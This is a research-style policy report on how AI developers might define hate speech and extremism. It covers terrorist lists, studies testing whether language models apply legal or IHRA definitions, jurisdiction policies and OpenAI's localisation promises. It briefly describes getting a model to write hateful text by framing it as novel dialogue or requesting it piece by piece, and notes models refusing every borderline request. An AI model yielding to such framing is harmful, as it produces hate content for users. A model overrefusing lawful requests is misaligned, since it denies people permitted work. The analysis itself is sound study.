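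Ammori took the case to the Supreme Court, which heard it on November 4 and 5, 2026. Her barrister argued that the group's aims were consistent with liberal democratic values and stressed that only three of its 385 actions met the definition of terrorism, according to The Jewish Chronicle's *Supreme Court defers verdict on Palestine Action ban appeal* (2026). The government replied that serious damage to property can be terrorism even without violence against people. Jewish organisations intervened on both sides. The judges have yet to rule.

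The UK's ban on Palestine Action has affected far more people than the group's activists. The Supreme Court heard that police had arrested more than 3,000 people for supporting the group, and a campaign organisation puts the figure at about 4,200, according to Al-Monitor's *UK government defends Palestine Action ban in Supreme Court* (2026). Many of those arrested were elderly.

A model following the British list could still write a leaflet against the war in Gaza or a speech criticising Elbit. The Court of Appeal stressed that both remain lawful, though it accepted that fear of arrest would deter some people from expressing such views. The model could easily identify and refuse a request for a placard declaring support for Palestine Action, but a newspaper column arguing that the ban is wrong would be harder to judge. The High Court accepted that the offence of inviting support could cause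 "genuine problems" for people campaigning against bans, because an argument for lifting a ban can turn into an argument for the group. The court was less worried about teachers and academics, whose context normally shows that they are informing people. If a model accepts a user's statement that a request is for a politics class, it would have that context too.

### How technology companies used the lists

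Technology companies faced the choice between lists and definitions years before chatbots became popular. In December 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced a shared database of hashes, which are digital fingerprints of images and videos. When one company removes a terrorist video, it can add the video's hash so that the others can find copies without exchanging the video. Each company applies its own rules to any match. In 2017 the same companies founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which took over the database.

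The companies had different definitions of terrorism, so they initially limited the database to material from groups on the UN's sanctions list. The UN list had the widest international backing, and using it meant they didn't have to decide which groups were terrorists. But nearly all the terrorist groups on it are Islamist. Researchers and civil liberties groups objected that the database therefore concentrated on Islamist material and largely missed the far right. This bias came from the list itself, so applying the list fairly would not prevent it.

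On March 15, 2019, a white supremacist killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed the attack live on Facebook. He did not belong to any group on the UN list. GIFCT's member companies shared hashes of the video anyway, and GIFCT then adopted a procedure for material that attackers film or stream. In 2021 it announced that it would also cover attackers' manifestos and branded publications by violent extremists. These additions depend on what the material is and how it relates to an attack, so they work more like a definition than a list.

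Tech Against Terrorism, a UN-supported organisation that helps smaller platforms, kept to official lists but used more of them. Its Terrorist Content Analytics Platform, launched in 2020, alerts companies to terrorist material on their services. The platform's inclusion policy relies on designations by the UN, the EU, the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The additional lists brought in neo-Nazi groups that the UN list could not cover. They also made the policy depend on which governments' lists were chosen, since adding Russia's would have brought in Meta.

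### Six groups, four lists

The table shows which lists included each of six groups at the end of 2025. The US column refers to the Secretary of State's list. The Base is a neo-Nazi network founded by an American.

| Group | UN | US | EU | UK | Lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISIS | Yes | Yes | Yes, under separate sanctions | Yes | 4 |
| Hamas | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| Hezbollah | No | Yes | Military wing only | Yes | 3, counting the EU |
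| The Base | No | No | Yes | Yes | 2 |
| Palestine Action | No | No | No | Yes | 1 |
| Ku Klux Klan | No | No | No | No | 0 |

A developer could turn these lists into at least three different rules:

| Rule | Groups covered | Total |
|---|---|---|
| On the UN list | ISIS | 1 |
| On any of the four lists | ISIS, Hamas, Hezbollah, The Base, Palestine Action | 5 |
| On at least three lists | ISIS, Hamas, Hezbollah | 3 |

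Under a rule that requires a group to be on at least three lists, Hezbollah's status can depend on whether a partial listing counts. The United States and the UK list the whole organisation, but the EU lists only its military wing, so the total falls to two if partial listings are excluded. The developer's decision on this would change the answer to a user who wants a campaign poster for one of Hezbollah's parliamentary candidates in Lebanon.

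Requiring several lists to agree protects a model from one government's unusual decision, such as a ban still before the courts. In this sample, it also leaves out The Base and so reproduces the bias towards covering Islamist groups that critics faulted GIFCT for. A threshold of two lists would include The Base and exclude Palestine Action, but a developer that chose two for that reason would be setting the threshold to fit the groups it already wanted to cover.

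None of these governments has listed the Ku Klux Klan, so no threshold would cover it. The Klan would easily meet Britain's 2024 definition of extremism, since it promotes a hateful ideology that aims to deny other people their rights. A model that relied only on lists could write a recruitment leaflet for the Klan, unless its separate rule on hate speech prohibited the text.

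## Do models apply an outside definition when given one?

The evidence so far suggests that models only partly apply an outside definition. They flag more text as hate speech when researchers give them a broader definition, and less when the definition is narrower. But in particular cases, a definition in the prompt often fails to override the model's existing concept of hate speech.

### Putting the definition into the model

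A developer can train a model on a definition by having people use it to label thousands of posts, then adjusting the model until its answers match their labels. The training data may not include the definition, so the model learns the labellers' mistakes too. If the definition changes, someone has to relabel the posts.

A definition in the prompt, perhaps with some worked examples, is easier to change, but the model has to interpret it again for each request.

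Another option is a classifier that reads a written policy at run time, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI released for anyone to download in October 2025. A platform gives it a policy and the text to check, and it reasons about the policy before giving a verdict. Older moderation classifiers learn one policy in training and need retraining to apply another. With gpt-oss-safeguard, a company could check a comment against German law and then against its own rules by swapping the policy. OpenAI acknowledged that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate, and that reasoning about each text takes time and computing power.

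A developer can also split a definition into narrow questions and have ordinary software combine the model's answers, as xList-Hate does. xList-Hate's software learns how to combine them from labelled examples. With a statute, a lawyer can write the rule for combining answers in advance, because the law already states which elements an offence requires.

### How researchers score the answers

Precision is the share of flagged posts that meet the definition. Recall is the share of posts meeting the definition that the model flags. Suppose 50 of 1,000 posts meet a definition, and a model flags 80, 40 of them correctly. Its precision is 40/80, or 0.5, and its recall is 40/50, or 0.8.

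The F1 score combines the two. It is twice the number of correct flags, divided by the sum of the posts the model flagged and the posts it should have flagged. Here that is 80/130, or about 0.62. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is less informative when few posts meet the definition. This model's accuracy is 95%, the same as that of a model that flagged nothing.

Some studies instead use Cohen's kappa, which measures how much two judges agree beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

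All these scores measure how well a model's answers match people's labels. If the labellers misapplied the definition, a model that applied it correctly would lose marks.

### Right and wrong definitions

*On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026) tested nine models on five collections of online comments, including gaming chats and replies to news stories. Each collection had its own definition of toxic or hateful content. The models first received only the name of the task, then also the collection's definition, labelled examples or both. Adding the definition raised average accuracy from 80.3% to 82.0%. Overall, extra instructions or examples corrected only 34.8% of the models' initial errors, and only 20.8% of those where the models had said they were more than 90% confident.

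The researchers also gave the models definitions from the wrong collections. Definitions limited to attacks on traits such as race and religion made the models flag too few posts, by 7 to 12 percentage points. Broad definitions that covered any disruptive behaviour mostly made them flag too many, by up to 13 points. The models were responding to the definitions, but their average stated confidence stayed between 85% and 91% whichever definition they had. A developer who pasted in the wrong section of a criminal code could not tell from the model's stated confidence that they had made a mistake. The researchers had asked the models to apply the definition, not to check whether it was the right one, so this isn't necessarily a fault in the models.

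One of the wrong definitions produced slightly higher accuracy than the right ones, at 82.6%. The labellers may not have followed their own definition exactly. If so, some of the "errors" that the models did not correct were sound readings of the definition, and the 34.8% figure makes the models look less responsive to definitions than they are.

Casanova and colleagues also found an easy way to predict how well a model will apply a definition. They asked each model to explain in its own words what makes content toxic, then measured how similar the explanation was to each collection's definition. Models with closer explanations tended to be more accurate on that collection, with a correlation of 0.41 after adjusting for each collection's difficulty. A developer could run this check before choosing a definition, though a correlation of that size allows for many exceptions.

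Adding detail to a definition doesn't reliably help models identify hate speech. Melis and colleagues used their 14 elements to build increasingly detailed definitions and tested them on three small models. Flan-T5, an older Google model, generally did better with a definition, while Llama 3 did best without one on two of the three datasets. For Mistral, a clause explaining that offensive content is not always hate speech cut errors on harmless but hateful-looking posts from 35% to 23%, but the model then missed more real hate speech. Changing the wording also didn't fix some errors. Llama 3 wrongly flagged about 94% of one group of posts that quoted hate speech to condemn it.

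### A definition the models already knew

Besides its definition of Holocaust denial, the IHRA has a working definition of antisemitism with a list of contemporary examples. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism* (Patel, Mehta and Blackburn, 2025) tested whether eight open models could apply this definition to 11,315 tweets. Human labellers using the same definition had judged 17% of the tweets antisemitic.

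The researchers first asked the models whether each tweet was antisemitic, without defining the word. Adding IHRA's short definition left most models' scores unchanged or slightly lower. Adding the examples as well raised most models' scores but lowered those of Llama 8B and Mistral 24B.

The best results came from a prompt that took the model through five steps, such as looking for sarcasm and asking whether the author was promoting antisemitism or raising awareness of it. With this prompt and a majority vote over 30 attempts at each tweet, Llama 70B reached an F1 score of 0.66, the highest in the study. When the researchers removed the steps one at a time, most models seemed to do slightly better without the step that told them to check the tweet against IHRA's definition. The useful steps were the researchers' own advice on how to read a tweet. A developer that adopts an outside definition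 will probably have to write similar advice itself.

On an earlier version of the same collection, Llama 70B with this prompt scored 0.73. GPT-3.5, an older model, had scored 0.70 after other researchers trained it on about 22,000 labelled posts. So a good prompt can match training, at least when the trained model started out weaker.

Patel and colleagues also asked each model, "What is the definition of antisemitism?" Five of the eight cited IHRA's. A developer might leave the word undefined in its own rule against antisemitism to stay out of the dispute over whether IHRA's examples cover legitimate criticism of Israel. Its model may still apply IHRA's definition, and nobody could tell that from reading the rule. This could also explain why adding the definition changed so little, since most of the models had already learned it.

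However, a model that can cite a definition doesn't necessarily follow it. All eight models flagged a tweet that accused Israel of making weapons for genocide and ethnic cleansing, though the labellers had not judged it antisemitic under IHRA's definition. They also flagged a tweet in which "likes" was misspelled as a slur, and one about a baseball player whose nickname resembles the same slur. The models seem to have flagged these tweets for containing alarming words, which is not a criterion in any definition of antisemitism.

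### Applying German criminal law

Researchers have tested models on German law more thoroughly than on most countries' laws, partly because Zufall and colleagues had already split its main hate speech offence into steps. In *Conditioning Large Language Models on Legal Systems?*, Ludwig, Zesch and Zufall (2025) tested four models on 150 invented but realistic posts. Legal experts had judged whether each post broke section 130(1) of the Criminal Code, which covers incitement to hatred. The researchers gave the models varying amounts of legal information, from the number of a constitutional article to court definitions with examples.

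| Who judged the posts | What they were given | Agreement with legal experts (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| Other legal experts | Not applicable | 0.79 |
| Laypeople | The offence split into steps | 0.48 |
| Laypeople | The text of the statute | 0.31 |
| Command R+ | The number of the free speech article in the constitution | 0.41 |
| Phi-3 | The number of section 130(1) | 0.41 |
| Llama 3.1 | Steps, court definitions and examples | 0.39 |
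| Qwen 2 | The number of section 130(1) | 0.29 |

At their best, three of the models scored between the two groups of laypeople, and Qwen 2 scored slightly below both. All the models except Llama 3.1 did best with hardly any legal information. To find out why, the researchers asked Command R+ whether the same posts broke other sections of the code. Its answers agreed with the experts' verdicts on incitement to hatred at 0.48 when the prompt named section 324, which concerns water pollution, but at only 0.32 when it named section 130 itself. For section 1000, which doesn't exist, agreement was 0.41. The model was apparently judging something like whether each post was hateful, whichever section the prompt named.

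A statute's wording affected the model's answers more than a citation alone did. When the researchers pasted in the text of an irrelevant section, the model's agreement with the experts fell to 0.07 or less, as it should. A rule that says only "follow section 130 of the German Criminal Code" may therefore add little to the effect of the word "hate" elsewhere in the prompt, so a developer should include the statute's text.

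Ludwig and colleagues found that splitting the offence into steps without defining the terms usually made the models worse. Adding the courts' definitions to those steps improved all four models. The models were fairly good at recognising calls for violence, with a kappa of up to 0.68, but their kappa never exceeded 0.05 for incitement to hatred, the central term of the offence. Laypeople also find incitement harder to recognise than calls for violence, so the difficulty may lie partly in the legal concept.

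von Cossel (2026), in *Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping*, gave more of the work to software. A legal researcher drew section 130(1) as a tree of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a post targets a protected group and whether it could disturb the public peace. A model answered each question using a short note on the relevant case law, and the software combined the answers by fixed rules. The tree took the researcher about eight hours to build and refine.

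With the tree, three of the six models reached a precision of 0.80 to 0.86 and a recall of 0.82 to 0.89 on 868 posts where two lay labellers had agreed. When the same models judged each post from a single prompt, their precision was 0.34 to 0.49. They did little better when the prompt included the same legal definitions and explained how the elements fit together. Without the tree, most models also flagged posts about Holocaust denial, which is an offence under a different subsection.

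The method worked poorly with GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, which found only 14% of the punishable posts, because a single wrong "no" to a required question clears a post. Scores were also lower on 102 posts that a legal expert had labelled. GPT-4o had the highest precision on those posts, 0.62, catching eight of the nine punishable ones and wrongly flagging five others. Nine posts are too few for a firm conclusion, and von Cossel is affiliated with the Rulemapping Group, so an independent test would be useful.

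A tree also builds in one lawyer's reading of the law. Von Cossel concludes that a post saying ethnic Germans deserve to be "wiped out and replaced" isn't punishable under the part of section 130(1) he examines. His reason is that the public peace test requires a realistic threat of exclusion, which a majority group does not face. A developer that adopted this tree would also adopt that conclusion, which would surprise many users.

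The most recent of these German studies covers insult and defamation (sections 185 to 187). In *MUCnoHARM@GermEval Shared Task 2026*, Gnadt, Meidinger and Aßenmacher (2026) tested models on 3,263 German tweets, about 13% of which were criminal. They averaged the F1 scores for criminal and lawful tweets, which gives higher figures than F1 for the criminal tweets alone. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.440 when the prompt contained only the numbers and titles of the sections, and 0.716 when the researchers split the law into six steps and added similar tweets with their labels. The design doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the steps and how much from the examples. A simple word-matching program that copied the label of the most similar known tweet scored 0.644, much higher than GPT-5.5 with only the section numbers and titles.

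Gnadt and colleagues also trained a small Google model, Gemma-4 E4B, on the labelled tweets. Its score rose from 0.659 with its best prompt to 0.741, slightly above GPT-5.5's. The trained model was right on 70% of the tweets it flagged but missed 57% of the criminal ones. A larger Gemma model with a good prompt missed only 26%, but more than half of its flags were wrong. The researchers recommend using such models to sort posts for human review, not to moderate alone, but a chatbot that has to answer a user within seconds has no human reviewer.

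### Using only what rival definitions share

When two respected definitions conflict, a developer can restrict its rule to what both cover. Halevy, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2026) took this approach in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Antisemitic Incident Classification*, using IHRA's definition of antisemitism and its main rival, the Jerusalem Declaration, which a group of scholars published in 2021. They started with reports of campus incidents collected by the AMCHA Initiative, an American group that monitors antisemitism. They dropped three of its categories, all concerning hostility to Israel, because the two definitions disagree on them, and kept nine, such as physical assault, damage to Jewish property and the use of historical antisemitic tropes.

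The researchers then asked GPT-4o to sort 4,410 reports into these categories. Defining the categories raised its F1 score from 56% to 67% for those that mainly involve speech, but didn't help with those that involve physical acts, where worked examples were more useful. This makes sense, since assault hardly needs defining, but a model may misjudge what counts as denigration. The model did much worse on 224 student newspaper articles, where it found about half of the 19 antisemitic incidents and nearly three-quarters of its flags were false alarms.

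The overlap method should make a rule easier to defend, because people who accept either definition have reason to accept everything the rule covers. But it doesn't make the rule neutral. A model that treats everything outside the overlap as acceptable applies the more permissive definition on every disputed point. A model can avoid this when classifying a post by reporting that the definitions conflict, but when asked to write the post, it has to decide whether to do so.

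The method also works only for definitions that already have a lot in common. None of the three statements about Ruritanians and the Blue Lamp would break all ten of the hate speech rules compared earlier, because American law protects all three. A rule based on the overlap of all ten would cover little more than incitement to imminent violence, so the developer would have to leave some countries out to cover more.

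Someone also has to check the wording of the combined rule. Halevy and colleagues used a general definition of antisemitism in their prompt to avoid prejudging the disputed categories. But the prompt's description of "antisemitic expression" still referred to the US State Department's definition, which is the IHRA definition. A model that had learned this connection could have applied the disputed categories anyway.

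### Newer models

Most of the models in these studies date from 2023 to 2025, and many are small enough to run on a single computer. Developers now deploy much stronger ones. GPT-5.5's result suggests that a stronger model still needs to be told what the law means, but the researchers had switched off the models' reasoning modes, and reasoning might have helped.

Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested four newer models in September 2026, including versions from the DeepSeek and GLM families. They used HateCheck, a set of short test sentences, and compared 421 sentence patterns in which only the target group changed. All four models scored above 95% on the full set, with hateful and harmless sentences weighted equally. HateCheck's sentences are simpler than most real posts, and the set has been public since 2021, so the models may have seen it in training.

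Even so, two of the models were 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points more likely to miss hateful statements about women than identical statements about other groups. One of them, Hy4 Preview, let through "I really can't stand women like you" but flagged the same sentence about every other group. When it missed a statement about women, its stated reason was often that the speaker was expressing a personal dislike.

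Wang and Song then added HateCheck's own definition to the prompt. It lists sex as a protected characteristic, but the gap did not close. One model also began to miss hateful statements about immigrants, whom the definition doesn't mention. If other models behave the same way, a developer that adopts a closed list such as Canada's could lose protection for refugees without gaining much for the groups on the list. It would need to test each group separately, because a model can score 95% overall and still have a gap like this.

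### Judging text and writing it

In all these studies, a model judges existing text, but a developer's rule mainly governs what the model writes. Doing well at one doesn't guarantee doing well at the other. A model that can't tell lawful from unlawful text could still avoid writing unlawful text by refusing every borderline request, and a classification test would not measure how many lawful requests it refused. A model that classifies posts perfectly might still write a hateful one if a user described it as dialogue for a novel or asked for it one harmless-looking paragraph at a time.

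A more direct test would ask a model for the same texts under each of two definitions. For instance, the comic poem about the refugee hostel falls under the UN's definition of hate speech but not under Canada's criminal law. A model that applied the definitions and refused whatever they covered would write the poem with the Canadian text in its system message and refuse with the UN's. If it refused both times, it would be following its own idea of hate speech, regardless of the definition it was given.

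## Which country's definition should apply to a user?

A developer that adopts national definitions has to decide which country's definition to use in each conversation. Otherwise, the model may apply one country's definition by default, and the user's language strongly affects which one.

### What models assume

Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, gave 60 short prompts about public rules to seven models, four from American developers and three from Chinese ones. The prompts, such as "Legal protections for freedom of expression", named no country. The researchers ran each one in English and Mandarin Chinese under three conditions: no system message, a system message with an instruction to answer directly and concisely, and one with an instruction to give a single best answer. An annotator read all 2,520 answers and recorded which country's rules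 each one assumed.

When the models had to give a single answer, 74.5% of their English answers assumed US rules and 53.3% of their Chinese answers assumed China's rules. In the other two conditions, only about a quarter of the English answers assumed US rules, and most of the rest compared several countries or described general principles. Requiring a single answer made much less difference in Chinese, where nearly half the answers assumed China's rules even without that requirement.

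The pattern held for all seven models, wherever their developers were based. When forced to choose, the Chinese-developed models assumed US rules in 81.1% of their English answers, compared with 69.6% for the American ones. One possible reason is that Americans wrote much of the English training text, but the study can't separate this from other causes, such as hidden instructions from the companies that run the models.

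The study covers only two languages, and most of its prompts concern matters such as taxes and pensions, with none about hate speech or extremism. But the same habit could easily mislead someone who asks about speech. A user in Berlin might ask in English whether it is legal to post a call for shops to stop serving an ethnic minority. A model that assumed American law would answer yes, although a German court might rule the post illegal.

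A user's language does not reliably show where they are. Wang and Suresh point out that immigrants, international students and diaspora communities often write in whichever language they find easiest. English is an official language in dozens of countries, including Canada and India, whose hate speech laws differ widely. Germany has a large Turkish-speaking population, so a model that assumed people writing in Turkish were in Turkey could apply Turkey's law on the Armenian genocide to people in Berlin.

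An internet address or the country of a user's account can indicate where the user is, but that may not be the country that matters. Someone in Boston could be writing a leaflet to hand out in Paris. If a user asks a legal question without naming a country, the researchers recommend that the model ask for the location or state which country's rules it is describing. They acknowledge that frequent questions would burden users, especially newcomers who don't know the local terms. When the user wants new text, the model also needs a rule for deciding whether to write it.

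### Four policies

Suppose users in Paris, Boston and Ankara each ask a model to write a paragraph for a public blog stating that the Ottoman government committed genocide against the Armenians. The paragraph is lawful in France and the United States. In Turkey, prosecutors could treat it as an insult to the nation under Article 301 of the penal code, although the article exempts criticism and the justice minister must approve each case. The table shows what the model would do under four policies.

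| Policy | Paris | Boston | Ankara | Does the developer need the user's location? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The strictest rule everywhere | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | No |
| The user's local rule | Write | Write | Probably refuse | Always |
| A common minimum | Write | Write | Write | No |
| One global rule with local legal exceptions | Write | Write | Write, unless Turkish law obliges the developer to withhold it | Only for the exceptions |

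Applying the strictest rule everywhere is simple, but it lets the most restrictive government decide what everyone else can write. It can also prohibit every answer to a question. Cyprus made it a crime to deny the Armenian genocide in 2015, so a model that followed both Cypriot and Turkish law might be unable to tell a student in Boston that the killings were genocide or that they weren't.

The local rule has a better justification, because voters in different countries have chosen different limits on speech. This is a good reason to let the limits on an insulting leaflet vary between countries, but a poor reason to give people in two cities different accounts of the same historical event. The rule also treats whatever is legal as acceptable. A paragraph *denying* the Armenian genocide is probably lawful in all three cities, because French denial law requires a conviction by a French or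 international court, and there has been none. A model that followed local law would therefore write the denial for all three users but the accurate paragraph for only two.

Under a common minimum, the model would refuse only what every country prohibits, which is little more than incitement to imminent violence. It would again write the denial for everyone. The developer would also risk breaking the law in Turkey, where a court in Ankara blocked access to some of Grok's posts in July 2025 after the chatbot reportedly insulted President Erdoğan.

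Under the fourth policy, the developer uses one definition for all users except where a law requires a different one. If its global rule prohibited denying events that historians have established, the model would refuse to write a denial of the deportations and killings for users in any of the three cities.

This policy is also the hardest to evade by hiding one's location. A virtual private network (VPN) routes a user's traffic through another country. If a model followed local law, someone in Munich who wanted a racist leaflet could use a VPN to appear to be in Boston, where the leaflet is legal. Under a global rule against hate speech, the VPN would remove only the German exceptions, and the model would still refuse. The policy still depends on the developer choosing a good global definition.

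### What OpenAI promises

OpenAI has adopted a version of the fourth policy. Under its October 2025 Model Spec, localisation (adapting a model to a particular country) must not override any principle above the "guideline" level in ChatGPT and OpenAI's other consumer products, except to comply with the law. Guidelines are the lowest level of authority and cover matters such as style. The default of truthfulness ranks one level above them, and the rules on hateful content and extremism rank far higher. OpenAI therefore couldn't have ChatGPT call the Armenian genocide "alleged" in Turkey to suit local opinion, but it could have ChatGPT leave out the word "genocide" if Turkish law required it.

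OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) allows ChatGPT's wording and tone to be adapted to a country, but not the substance of the facts or the balance between them. If the law requires ChatGPT to omit something, it must state in each affected answer what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the information. ChatGPT must also identify any information it adds, which would matter if a government required its official account to appear next to historians' accounts.

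A user in Ankara would then at least know that something was missing and could look for it elsewhere. That is much better than a silent omission, although a government could ban the notice too.

The exception for legal compliance is hard to assess because the clause doesn't define it. It could cover a court order addressed to OpenAI, a statute that applies to AI companies, or a law such as Article 301, which punishes the person who makes a statement and doesn't clearly oblige a company to do anything. The exception would stay narrow if OpenAI waited for a binding order, but if its lawyers tried to anticipate what a Turkish prosecutor might object to, ChatGPT could withhold more than Turkish courts would require, especially under a law as vague as Article 301.

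### National versions of ChatGPT

OpenAI aims for ten national or regional projects in the first phase of OpenAI for Countries, its programme for working with governments. Some have little to do with speech. In Estonia, OpenAI is testing a version of ChatGPT for students that incorporates the local curriculum. OpenAI says its partnership with Chile, announced in November 2026, supports public administration, civil servants' skills and local startups.

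Albergotti (2026) reported in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* that OpenAI was working with G42, an AI company chaired by a member of Abu Dhabi's royal family, on a version for the United Arab Emirates government. It would take account of the local dialect, political outlook and speech restrictions. One person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would present a political line consistent with the monarchy's. OpenAI planned to keep offering the global ChatGPT to the public there, but to adjust it where Emirati law prohibits content and tell users when it does so.

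The two versions could follow quite different rules, because OpenAI's promises about localisation cover only the products it offers directly to consumers. For those products, it has also promised never to intentionally compromise objectivity through system messages. It encourages businesses that build on its models, and organisations that buy ChatGPT subscriptions, to follow the same principles, but does not require them to. A version built for a government's own use would probably fall outside the promises, though the root rules would still apply. A Turkish ministry could probably tell its own assistant to present the official account of 1915, since an explicit instruction can override the default of truthfulness.

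Brazil is one example of a country whose local law applies to the public version of ChatGPT. For the 2026 general elections, its electoral court barred AI systems from ranking or recommending candidates, even when a user asks for a suggestion, according to The Rio Times' *Brazil Election A.I. Rules Tighten but Leave Key Gaps*. OpenAI responded with a public compliance plan, *Plano de Conformidade* (2026). Brazilian authorities can use an online portal to ask the company to remove or restrict content.

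It is unclear how much the Brazilian rule changed chatbots' behaviour. Citizen Digital's *Chatbots at the ballot box* reports that people were still asking Grok how to vote, and that the rule set no specific penalty. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT is "trained not to favor candidates", so its global rule may already have done most of what the court wanted. The user's location isn't an ideal test either. Brazilians living in Lisbon can vote for president, so a chatbot's advice in Portugal could affect the result as much as its advice in São Paulo.

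### When a national ruling reaches other countries

A Paris court faced a similar question in *LICRA v. Yahoo* (2000), when an anti-racism organisation and a Jewish students' union sued Yahoo because people in France could view Nazi memorabilia on its American auction site. Displaying such objects is generally an offence in France but legal in the United States. The judge ordered Yahoo to block access from France, and Yahoo objected that it couldn't reliably tell where its users were. A panel of experts estimated that internet addresses would identify about 70% of users in France, and that asking people to declare their nationality would raise the figure to nearly 90%. The judge considered this good enough and set a fine of 100,000 francs for each day of delay.

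By that standard, VPNs don't excuse a developer from applying local law. In January 2001 Yahoo banned most Nazi items from its auctions worldwide, though it denied that the French case was the reason. If the case contributed, a ruling about French users changed what Americans could buy and sell. AI developers may also be tempted to apply one strict rule everywhere, because it is easier to maintain than dozens of local ones. An American judge later declared the French order unenforceable in the United States, but an appeals court dismissed Yahoo's case in 2006 without settling the free speech question.

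A court can also openly seek to make its order apply worldwide. In *Glawischnig-Piesczek v. Facebook Ireland* (2019), an Austrian politician wanted Facebook to remove a post that called her a "corrupt oaf" and a "lousy traitor". The EU's Court of Justice held that EU law does not prevent a national court from ordering a platform to remove unlawful content worldwide, as long as the order respects international law. The order can cover identical copies, as well as "equivalent" posts that convey essentially the same message, provided the platform doesn't have to judge for itself which posts are equivalent.

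That condition would be difficult to meet for a chatbot, which rarely produces the same sentence twice. A filter could stop a model from calling a named politician a corrupt oaf, but an order not to write anything that meets Austria's definition of incitement to hatred would require a fresh judgement about every request. The court said platforms shouldn't have to make that kind of assessment. *Glawischnig-Piesczek* also permits worldwide orders without requiring them, and leaves the decision to national courts. A developer could therefore face an order from one country to withhold content worldwide, even where another country protects it. The French inquiry into Grok's posts about the gas chambers could raise the same question if a court has to decide what xAI must change and for which users.

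### Models whose location nobody controls

A user's location is harder to establish when another company builds an application on a developer's model. Requests may come from that company's server, so the developer may see a computer in Frankfurt when the user is in Vienna. The company usually knows more about its users and can name the relevant country in its instructions to the model. If it doesn't, the model has to use a global rule or guess the country from the user's language.

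The developer of a downloadable model can't find out where people use it. The developer can train the model to follow a global rule, but whoever runs it has to add any local exceptions and can also retrain it to ignore the rule. Albergotti suggests that people in countries with strict censorship may turn to models like these, some of which are becoming small enough to run on a phone. The user in Ankara could use one to write the paragraph about the Armenian genocide, as could the user in Munich to write the racist leaflet.

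## What gives an outside body the authority to define?

A developer that applies one definition to users everywhere has to explain why people in Paris, Boston and Ankara should all accept it. Taking the definition from an outside body helps only if that body has authority the developer lacks. That authority could come from a democratic mandate, the consent of states, expertise, or a fair procedure with a right of appeal.

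### Four grounds of authority

A body has a democratic mandate when the people who live under its definition can vote its members out. Canadians who dislike their country's new definition of hatred can vote for a party that promises to change it, but a Kenyan whose chatbot applies that definition can't.

State consent gives a treaty authority across borders, because governments agree to it on behalf of their populations. Nearly 90% of countries have ratified the ICCPR, the UN treaty on civil and political rights, according to Benesch's *But Facebook's Not a Country* (2020). But some of those governments never won a fair election, and ratifying states can exempt themselves from parts of a treaty. The United States attached five reservations, five understandings and four declarations to the ICCPR.

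Expertise is a reason to accept a finding of fact, such as the number of people killed at Auschwitz. It is a weaker reason to accept a judgement about how insulting a joke may be, because a historian's training doesn't settle that.

A procedure is fair when people can find out the rule, argue their side, get reasons for the decision and appeal. People who lose may accept the result more readily if someone independent has heard them.

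The table scores four kinds of body on each ground.

| Body | Democratic mandate | State consent | Expertise | Fair procedure with appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A parliament | Strong at home, none abroad | Its own state only | Mixed: members hear evidence, but few are specialists | Strong where debates are public and courts can review the law |
| UN Human Rights Committee | Weak: governments elect its members | Strong for the treaty, weaker for the committee's interpretations | Strong on human rights law | Partial: individuals can complain about states that accept the procedure |
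| IHRA | Weak: governments appoint the delegates | Partial: members agreed, but to non-binding texts | Strong on the Holocaust, weaker on the limits of political speech | Weak: no appeal |
| A scholarly association | None | None | Strong within its field | Partial: open debate, but no appeal |

A parliament has a strong claim to define these terms only if elections are free and courts are independent. Russia's parliament passed the country's extremism law, but Russians had little chance to vote out the people responsible. Even in a democracy, a majority can write a definition that a minority has good reason to reject, so the courts' power to review it matters.

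The UN's authority to define a term depends on which part of the UN wrote the definition. States ratified the ICCPR, and they elect the 18 experts on the Human Rights Committee who interpret it. No state ratified the UN Strategy's definition of hate speech, which came from the Secretary-General. A developer that calls it "the UN's definition" wrongly implies that it has some of the treaty's authority.

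Both governments and historians support IHRA's definition of Holocaust denial. Its definition of antisemitism also covers some statements about Israel, which historical knowledge is less useful for judging. If a model refuses to help with someone's essay under either definition, that person cannot appeal to IHRA.

A scholarly association's authority to define comes only from its expertise, and a vote of its members is a poor measure of that expertise, as the genocide scholars' resolution on Gaza showed. Research is a better guide because anyone with new evidence can challenge it, though researchers can take decades to settle a question.

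### Why not leave it to the company?

A company has no mandate from the people its definition affects. Frazier (2026), in *Interpreting Claude’s Constitution*, points out that a national constitution usually gets its authority from the consent of the governed, whereas Anthropic's staff wrote Claude's. Gilad Abiri, a legal scholar, argues in *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) that a company's constitution lacks the connection to a political community that gives law its legitimacy, however carefully the company drafts it. He proposes that the public take part in writing it.

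Others would rely on existing law. In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) use the term "legal alignment" for designing AI systems to follow legal rules, principles and methods. They argue that legislators in a democracy work in public and answer to voters, and that officials and judges often have to give reasons for their decisions. A company's policy team doesn't have to do any of this. Under their proposal, a model would follow the rules that bind a person doing the same task, whether or not the law covers AI. For example, a model writing an advertisement would not make fraudulent claims.

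This argument has two limits when applied to hate speech. Kolt and colleagues call legal alignment a "lower bound", to which developers can add other standards. A model that refused only what Canadian criminal law prohibits would meet that bound and still write the comic poem about refugees. Kolt and colleagues also list decisions that someone has to make before a model can follow the law, including which country's law applies, which areas of law matter and how to interpret them. If the developer makes those decisions, it is still setting much of the definition itself.

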